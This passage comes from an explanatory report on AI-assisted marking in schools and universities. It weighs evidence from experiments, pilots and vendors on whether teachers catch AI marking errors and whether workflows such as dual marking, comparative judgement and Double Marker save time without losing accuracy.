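The tasks also differ in how a teacher discovers the error. When FeedbackWriter wrongly labelled a criterion as missing, the assistant could look for the explanation in the essay and reverse the verdict if she found it, but nothing prompted her to look when it wrongly labelled a criterion as met. In Greece, the checklist exposed both kinds of error equally, so overly strict errors were no easier to notice than lenient ones.

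The assistants also said they formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's, while the Greek teachers saw the wrong score along with the work. Judging the work first may have protected the assistants from anchoring, but they were describing their own habits in interviews and couldn't report errors they hadn't noticed.

The software's logs don't establish whether markers notice the AI's mistakes. On first drafts, assistants reversed an average of 4.7 AI verdicts per essay on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which they think made the AI more accurate. That is plausible, but reversals could also have fallen because people checked less, and a different group of assistants used the tool on the second assignment. A school that tracks how often teachers change AI marks faces the same problem. To find out whether the marks were right, it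 needs someone to mark a sample without seeing the AI's marks.

Lu and colleagues conclude from the interviews that designers could make AI judgements stricter when they must choose between the two kinds of error. This makes sense for comments on a draft, where an unnecessary hint takes up a few minutes of the student's time. It is riskier for a final mark, because when the AI marked too harshly, the Greek teachers left much of the error uncorrected.

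### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Outside marking, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up. In one experiment, 93 per cent of people told about AI errors said they had noticed errors, compared with 82 per cent of those who weren't told. Megalokonomou doubts that a warning is enough for teachers. She argues that they need to see when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, and to practise challenging the AI. There are no published results on either warnings or that kind of practice for AI marks.

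*The impact of GenAI explanations on educators’ grading and feedback practices*, a company's summary of a study, from Claire Labs, reports that educators wrote better feedback when AI explained its grading in plain language, but their own grading didn't become significantly more accurate. An explanation could even make a wrong mark more persuasive, so a good test of explanations has to include some wrong marks.

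The Greek team has registered a trial to compare an AI grade alone with the same grade plus some context and a one-sentence reason (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*). Three more trials followed in 2026. *Teacher Biases and AI*, by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, concerns bias based on students' names. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* covers training in AI oversight, and *Does Shared Expertise Improve Learning?* looks at how teachers on an AI course learn from each other.

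| Topic | Teachers planned | Groups | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and explanations | 1,500 | No AI; AI grade; AI grade with context and a reason | January 2026 |
| Student names | 3,000 | No AI; ordinary chatbot; assistant built to be fair or harsh | July 2026 |
| Training | 1,200 | AI oversight; other digital tools; delayed start | June 2026 |
| Peer groups | 750 | Groups from one field; mixed groups | July 2026 |

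None of the four has published results, although all their planned end dates have passed. In August 2026, Monash Business School reported that the team was still developing its training programme and described work on bias and productivity as future projects.

The trial on explanations would fill the largest gap in the Greek experiment, because a third of the trial's teachers would mark without an AI grade. Comparing them with the other teachers would show how much of the apparent effect of a wrong suggestion is really anchoring. The trial would also test whether teachers both accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones.

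In the trial on names, each teacher marks one real handwritten script, and the researchers vary the name on it. If identical work gets different marks under different names, the researchers can check whether AI help narrows or widens the difference. An AI that marks harshly might lower every mark equally, or teachers might accept its low marks more readily for some students than for others.

The training trial is the most direct test of a remedy. All the teachers who start immediately take the same five-week course on using AI. For the next three weeks, half of them learn to evaluate AI output and spot errors, while the other half learn about digital tools that don't use AI. Both halves then grade work with AI suggestions of varying strictness. If the first half corrects more errors, the extra training probably caused it, though a survey at the end of a course can't show whether teachers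 would keep doing so through a term of marking.

Other remedies have only been proposed. Lu and colleagues suggest showing assistants how often people have agreed with the AI on each criterion, so that they can spend more time where it is often wrong. This could backfire if people agreed with the AI only because they hadn't checked its marks. Goulas and colleagues recommend designing tools to signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine AI advice as critically as a colleague's. This seems at odds with their own explanation that teachers keep harsh marks because they think the AI is competent. None of the registered trials is designed to test whether teachers correct more errors if they decide on a mark before seeing the AI's.

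## Can a teacher keep independent judgement and still save time?

A teacher who reads every script and decides every mark herself can still save time with AI, but only on the rest of the job, mostly writing comments. Larger savings usually mean that nobody reads some of the work properly. A large UK pilot faced this conflict, and its organisers think they have found a way to avoid it. So far there is little evidence that any workflow both saves time and keeps marks accurate.

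### The conflict in the Jisc pilot

Jisc planned a pilot from September 2025 to August 2026 to find out whether AI could reduce the work of marking in a way that staff and students would accept. According to Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025), 14 colleges and 21 universities were trying Graide, Keath or TeacherMatic, three tools built for education. A second strand, announced in Jisc's *Expanding the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025), let staff use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot instead. Universities had to tell students that they were taking part, and some ran the tools only on old assignments.

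Jisc set few rules, but it required a person to oversee all AI marking and feedback. This proved difficult because staff could be swayed by AI feedback that looked comprehensive, or could glance at the work and click "next". The pilot was meant to save time, so staff had to trust the tool to some extent, and Jisc didn't put the problem down to laziness. A lecturer who carefully studies both the essay and the AI's feedback may as well have marked the essay without AI.

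Tom Moule, Jisc's senior AI specialist, described the same tension in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026), and said that AI is unlikely to become common in summative marking until someone resolves it. By May, he was describing the benefit as letting academics "do more with the same", Times Higher Education reported, by giving richer and quicker feedback for the same effort. This is a reasonable aim, but it wouldn't reduce their workload. Some institutions had already used the time they saved to set extra practice tasks, according to Jisc's *Formative First* (2026), so their staff may have been just as busy.

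Something similar may be happening in schools. In a survey reported in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'* (Kenney, 2026), half of teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had reduced their hours. One in ten said it had added work. The survey covered all uses of AI, so the figures for marking could be quite different.

Jisc's early findings came from group sessions, feedback forms and conversations, which can reveal problems but can't measure time saved. Its report of 3 November 2026 brought together the pilot's evidence. Student Voice AI's *Jisc’s pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026) says the report found AI most useful for limited tasks, such as expanding a teacher's notes and structuring feedback, with the teacher still making the judgement. The company sells software for analysing student comments, and its one-line summary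 of the report gives no times or error rates.

### How many scripts does it take to save time?

Suppose a teacher takes 10 minutes to mark a script by hand: 5 to read it, 1 to decide the mark and 4 to write comments. Setting up an AI tool takes her another 90 minutes, because she has to write the prompt, add the mark scheme and test it. (All of these times are invented.) The number of scripts she needs before the tool saves any time is:

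break-even point = set-up time ÷ minutes saved per script

If she reviews each AI draft in 6 minutes, she saves 4 minutes a script and breaks even at 23 scripts (90 ÷ 4 = 22.5). If she uses dual marking, judging each script before she sees the AI's output, and takes 9 minutes, she saves only 1 minute a script and breaks even at 90 scripts.

| Scripts | By hand | Reviewing AI drafts | Dual marking |
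|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 hours | 4 hours 30 minutes | 6 hours |
| 90 | 15 hours | 10 hours 30 minutes | 15 hours |
| 150 | 25 hours | 16 hours 30 minutes | 24 hours |

For a single class of 30, reviewing drafts saves half an hour, while dual marking adds an hour. Dual marking makes more sense for a big university course or an assignment a department sets every year, although someone still has to retest the tool when the model changes.

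The result is very sensitive to the time per script. If dual marking takes 9.5 minutes instead of 9, the break-even point doubles to 180 scripts. At 10 minutes, she never breaks even. This is a real possibility, since the AI drafts saved no time in the Michigan trial and slightly slowed assistants down in the Princeton one.

A school that recorded only the teacher's 6 minutes of review also couldn't tell how she had spent them. She might have read the whole essay for 5 minutes and spent 1 minute on the AI's draft, or skimmed the essay for 2 minutes and spent 4 polishing the AI's comments.

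If she reads everything at her usual speed and decides the mark herself, 6 of the original 10 minutes are fixed. AI can then save her at most the 4 minutes of writing, or 40 per cent. Teachers who write longer comments could save more. But a company that advertises a saving of 80 or 90 per cent on essays may be assuming that teachers won't read them in full.

### AI first or teacher first?

In the most obvious workflow, the tool marks every script first and the teacher then reviews its marks and comments. This is quick, but the Greek experiment suggests that when the AI's mark is wrong, the teacher's mark will move towards it.

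Dual marking reverses the order. In the version that Jisc describes, the teacher:

1. reads the student's work and makes notes on it;
2. opens the AI's feedback and compares it with her notes;
3. gives the tool her notes on both the work and its feedback;
4. gets a second draft from the tool, and checks it.

Jisc suggests that a teacher can save time by concentrating on how well the work succeeds overall and on anything that stands out, while the AI checks each criterion and writes detailed feedback. TeacherMatic and custom assistants built with ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini can support this.

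This division of labour is sensible, but it protects some judgements better than others. If she has noted that an essay is "well argued, thin on evidence", she can tell that an AI comment praising its evidence is probably wrong. If the AI marks the fourth criterion as not met and her notes don't mention it, she has no independent view to compare with. She must either reread the essay, which takes time, or trust the tool. Writing down a provisional mark in step 1, and a quick judgement on any criterion that carries a lot of marks, would help.

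The second draft needs care too. By then the tool has her notes, so its agreement with them is not a second opinion.

Jisc calls dual marking a successful approach, but its account includes no timings or comparison of marks. The closest thing to a test is the Princeton experiment, where assistants graded each answer before seeing the AI's draft and saved no time. However, comments were optional in that experiment. Dual marking might save more time for a teacher who must write a page on every essay, because there is more writing for the AI to draft.

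### A tool that learns from the teacher's comments

Graide suggests comments that the teacher has already written about similar work, so she has to mark some answers herself before it can help. Jisc compares her to a master checking an apprentice's work.

According to Say (2022), in *University of Birmingham team develops AI platform for academic marking*, Graide grew out of a physics PhD and was designed for mathematics and science. The approach makes most sense in these subjects because many students can make the same mistake, whereas two history essays rarely go wrong in exactly the same way. If 40 of 120 students forget to convert grams to kilograms, the teacher can explain the mistake once and confirm the same comment for the other 39.

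Graide's developers estimated in 2022 that the tool cut grading time by 89 per cent. They were assessing their own product, and even if the figure was accurate for the work they tried it on, it may not apply to essays. The saving also depends on how carefully the teacher checks. Each comment the tool suggests reflects her own judgement, but she made that judgement about a different student's answer. If she misread one script and wrote an unfair comment, the tool may offer it again for every similar answer, and she may be inclined to accept it because she recognises her own words.

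### Reading only some of the scripts

A teacher could save much more time by letting the AI mark everything and checking a sample. With 100 scripts and the times above, set-up and marking 20 scripts by hand would take her 4 hours 50 minutes, compared with 16 hours 40 minutes for marking all 100 by hand. If she marks the sample without seeing the AI's marks, she can find out whether the tool is too harsh or too generous on average.

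A sample is much worse at finding individual mistakes. Suppose the tool has made a serious error on 5 of the 100 scripts. A random sample of 20 will include one of them on average, and has about a one in three chance of including none. Some students whose scripts were not checked will probably keep a badly wrong mark.

Like Ofqual, the University of Cambridge sees promise in using large gaps between AI and human marks to flag work for another look. But a person must mark every assignment first, so a teacher working alone saves no time. She spends a little longer and gets a check on her marking.

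Using AI as the second marker could save time where a course already has two people marking everything. If second marking takes 10 minutes a script, 100 scripts take 1,000 minutes. If the AI flagged 20 of them for the human second marker, that person would need only 200 minutes. But mistakes made by both the first marker and the AI would go unnoticed, and some universities, including LSE, forbid the arrangement.

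### Comparing pairs of scripts

Comparative judgement avoids marking altogether. A judge decides which of two pieces of writing is better, without a mark scheme. Software combines many of these decisions into a rank order and a score for each piece. A piece judged better than strong pieces gets a higher score than one judged better than weak pieces, so the judges don't have to compare every possible pair.

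No More Marking, an English company, has used the method to assess about 3 million pieces of writing, and added AI judges in 2025. Schools choose how many of the decisions to leave to AI. No More Marking recommends a mix that takes teachers 10 to 15 minutes, with a teacher still seeing every response twice. If that is the time for one teacher judging a class of 30, she has to make 30 comparisons, at 20 to 30 seconds each. That may be enough to tell which of two short pieces is better, but it isn't enough to read two long essays properly.

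In *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking’s AI tool*, Davies interviewed four teachers at a group of London schools that used the tool. One said that scoring 100 essays by hand, without writing any feedback, would take at least four hours. Two had handed all the judging over to AI and were satisfied with the results, but that saves time by removing the teacher's judgement.

Davies says that trials showed the AI to be more consistent than teachers, but the agreement rates for English in the same article are slightly lower for AI (80 to 85 per cent) than for teachers (85 to 90 per cent). In a history trial, the AI agreed with the human decisions 77 per cent of the time. This is well above the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance, but it's hard to say how good it is without knowing which pairs of essays the AI and the teachers disagreed on. A disagreement does no harm if the two essays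 are nearly equal, but it could if the AI preferred a poor essay to an excellent one.

### Double Marker

Schools want GCSE mock exams marked against the exam board's mark scheme, which comparative judgement alone doesn't do. In 2026 No More Marking introduced a system for English mocks that tries to fill this gap. Its *Double Marker* sets out the process in 12 steps, summarised below.

1. Pupils write in printed booklets with a barcode on every page. The school cuts off the spines, scans the pages and uploads them.
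2. The AI compares the answers within each school and puts them on a scale, for example from 0 to 40.
3. It compares a 20 per cent sample from every school with the others, so that all the schools share one scale. A stronger school's marks might then run from 4 to 39 and a weaker one's from 0 to 36.
4. Teachers mark a sample of answers with the exam board's mark scheme. They can't see the AI's marks.
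5. The software adjusts the AI marks to fit the teachers'. It corrects any overall harshness or generosity, and brings individual marks as close as it can.
6. Where a teacher and the AI differ widely, the system flags the answer. A senior marker can override the AI.

Step 5 is necessary because a ranking can't show how good the work is. In the simplest case, the best answer in the group starts with 40 out of 40 because it ranked first. If teachers marking the sample think answers of that quality deserve about 34, the software lowers the top of the scale.

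Because teachers mark blind in this design, the AI can't pull their marks towards its own, and their marks provide an independent check on the tool. But this covers only the answers that teachers mark, the equivalent of six or seven scripts each. In an invented school with 240 pupils and eight English teachers, that comes to about 52 scripts, or just over a fifth of the work. The rest have no teacher's mark to compare with the AI's, so they can't trigger the flag in step 6. If the school then uses the mock to choose GCSE tiers, most of those decisions will depend on the AI's ranking.

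No More Marking ran a pilot with 14 secondary schools in June and July 2026, using Year 10 mocks in English Language and Literature. The company says the pilot was very successful. It reported that schools got their marks and feedback within two weeks of the exam, heads of department found the marks accurate, and teachers liked having less to mark. But the company is describing its own product, and its account contains no figures for accuracy, including how far the final marks were from the teachers', or for how often a senior marker overruled the AI.

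Even a close match between the two sets of marks would need careful interpretation, because the software has adjusted one set to fit the other. A fairer test would use answers that teachers mark blind and the company leaves out of the adjustment.

The claim about time is also hard to check. No More Marking says it cuts marking workload by about 90 per cent. That is right for a teacher who has six or seven scripts to deal with instead of about 65, or two full classes. For a teacher with one class of 30, the cut is nearer 78 per cent. Neither figure includes printing and scanning, which took one school's reprographics staff a couple of hours for about 240 pupils. If the marks are right, an English department would still save a lot of time.

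No More Marking planned a second run with 50 schools after the October half-term and a third for January 2027. The autumn run was free. The company had quoted £700 plus VAT for an earlier version of its Year 10 English mocks.

### Marking alongside the AI in Yorkshire

Wensleydale School in the Yorkshire Dales tried using AI to mark mock exams in subjects with long written answers. The trial gave teachers more work, and they still marked the papers themselves, according to EdExec's *Yorkshire School Trials AI to Mark Exams Amid Workload and Cost Concerns*, which draws on a BBC report. The head teacher, Julia Polley, hoped AI would provide quicker, more detailed feedback and reduce the bias that can arise when teachers know whose work they are marking.

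The extra work is a necessary part of the trial, because a school needs human marks to test the tool against. Deepshikha calls the same arrangement at Queen Mary "shadow marking". A school that leaves this period out of its calculations will underestimate how long the tool takes to save more time than it has used.

Each long answer cost about 45p to process, so one round of mocks would cost £675 for a year group of 150 pupils who each write ten long answers. This might be good value if it replaced a week of marking, but during the trial the school paid for the processing and still did the marking.

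### More drafts in Singapore

Singapore's education ministry built its own tool, Markly. Geography teachers in secondary schools and junior colleges can already use it, and some schools are piloting it for English, history and social studies. Tushara (2026) explains in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* that the teacher marks three to five scripts in detail and feeds them in so that the tool can imitate her marking and comments. It then drafts feedback on the other scripts, and she has to review that feedback before students see it.

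Ghazali Abdul Wahab, who teaches English at Canberra Secondary School, used Markly to take a class through six drafts of one piece of writing. He said this took three weeks and would have taken practically a whole term by hand. He turned off the tool's grades so that students would concentrate on the comments, and he graded the finished work himself without AI.

This is a good way to keep an independent judgement, because the AI does the repetitive work on early drafts and the teacher reads the draft that counts without seeing an AI mark. But the time comparison is one teacher's estimate, and it sets six rounds of feedback with AI against six without. Without the tool he would probably have given fewer rounds, perhaps one or two, so he may not have spent less time marking than before. His students did get far more feedback, which is the "more with the same" that Moule described.

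### Which workflows have evidence on both accuracy and time?

There is no good evidence that any of these workflows saves time while keeping marks accurate. The Michigan and Princeton trials come closest, because the researchers recorded how long assistants took and assessed the quality of their work. But they judged comments and revisions, not the accuracy of the final marks, and found no time saving in either trial.

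| Workflow | Evidence on quality | Evidence on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI draft first, then review | Michigan: better student revisions | Michigan: no saving |
| Teacher judges first | Princeton: more comments, and more specific ones | Princeton: slightly slower |
| Tool that learns from comments (Graide) | Participants' impressions | Developers' estimate |
| Checking the disagreements | A proposal, not yet a trial | None |
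| Comparing pairs, with AI judges | Agreement rates from the company's trials | Estimates by the company and teachers |
| Double Marker | Heads of department's opinions | Company's estimate |
| Markly | A teacher's and a student's opinions | A teacher's estimate |

The impressive results are estimates, mostly by people who make or chose the tool, and the measured results are disappointing. The estimates could still be right, because assistants in both trials wrote more comments when they had AI drafts. A tool that replaces most of a teacher's reading, as Double Marker does, almost certainly saves time, but nobody has measured how many wrong marks result.

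Researchers can measure the reliability of marking and the time it takes in the same study. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* did this for English exam essays, comparing ordinary marking with three alternatives, including comparisons of pairs of essays. The markers were human, but the same design would work with AI. A large department could try a small version with its next set of mocks by dividing the scripts at random between its usual marking and the new workflow and recording the total time each took, including set-up and scanning. Two teachers would then re-mark some scripts from each group without seeing any earlier marks.
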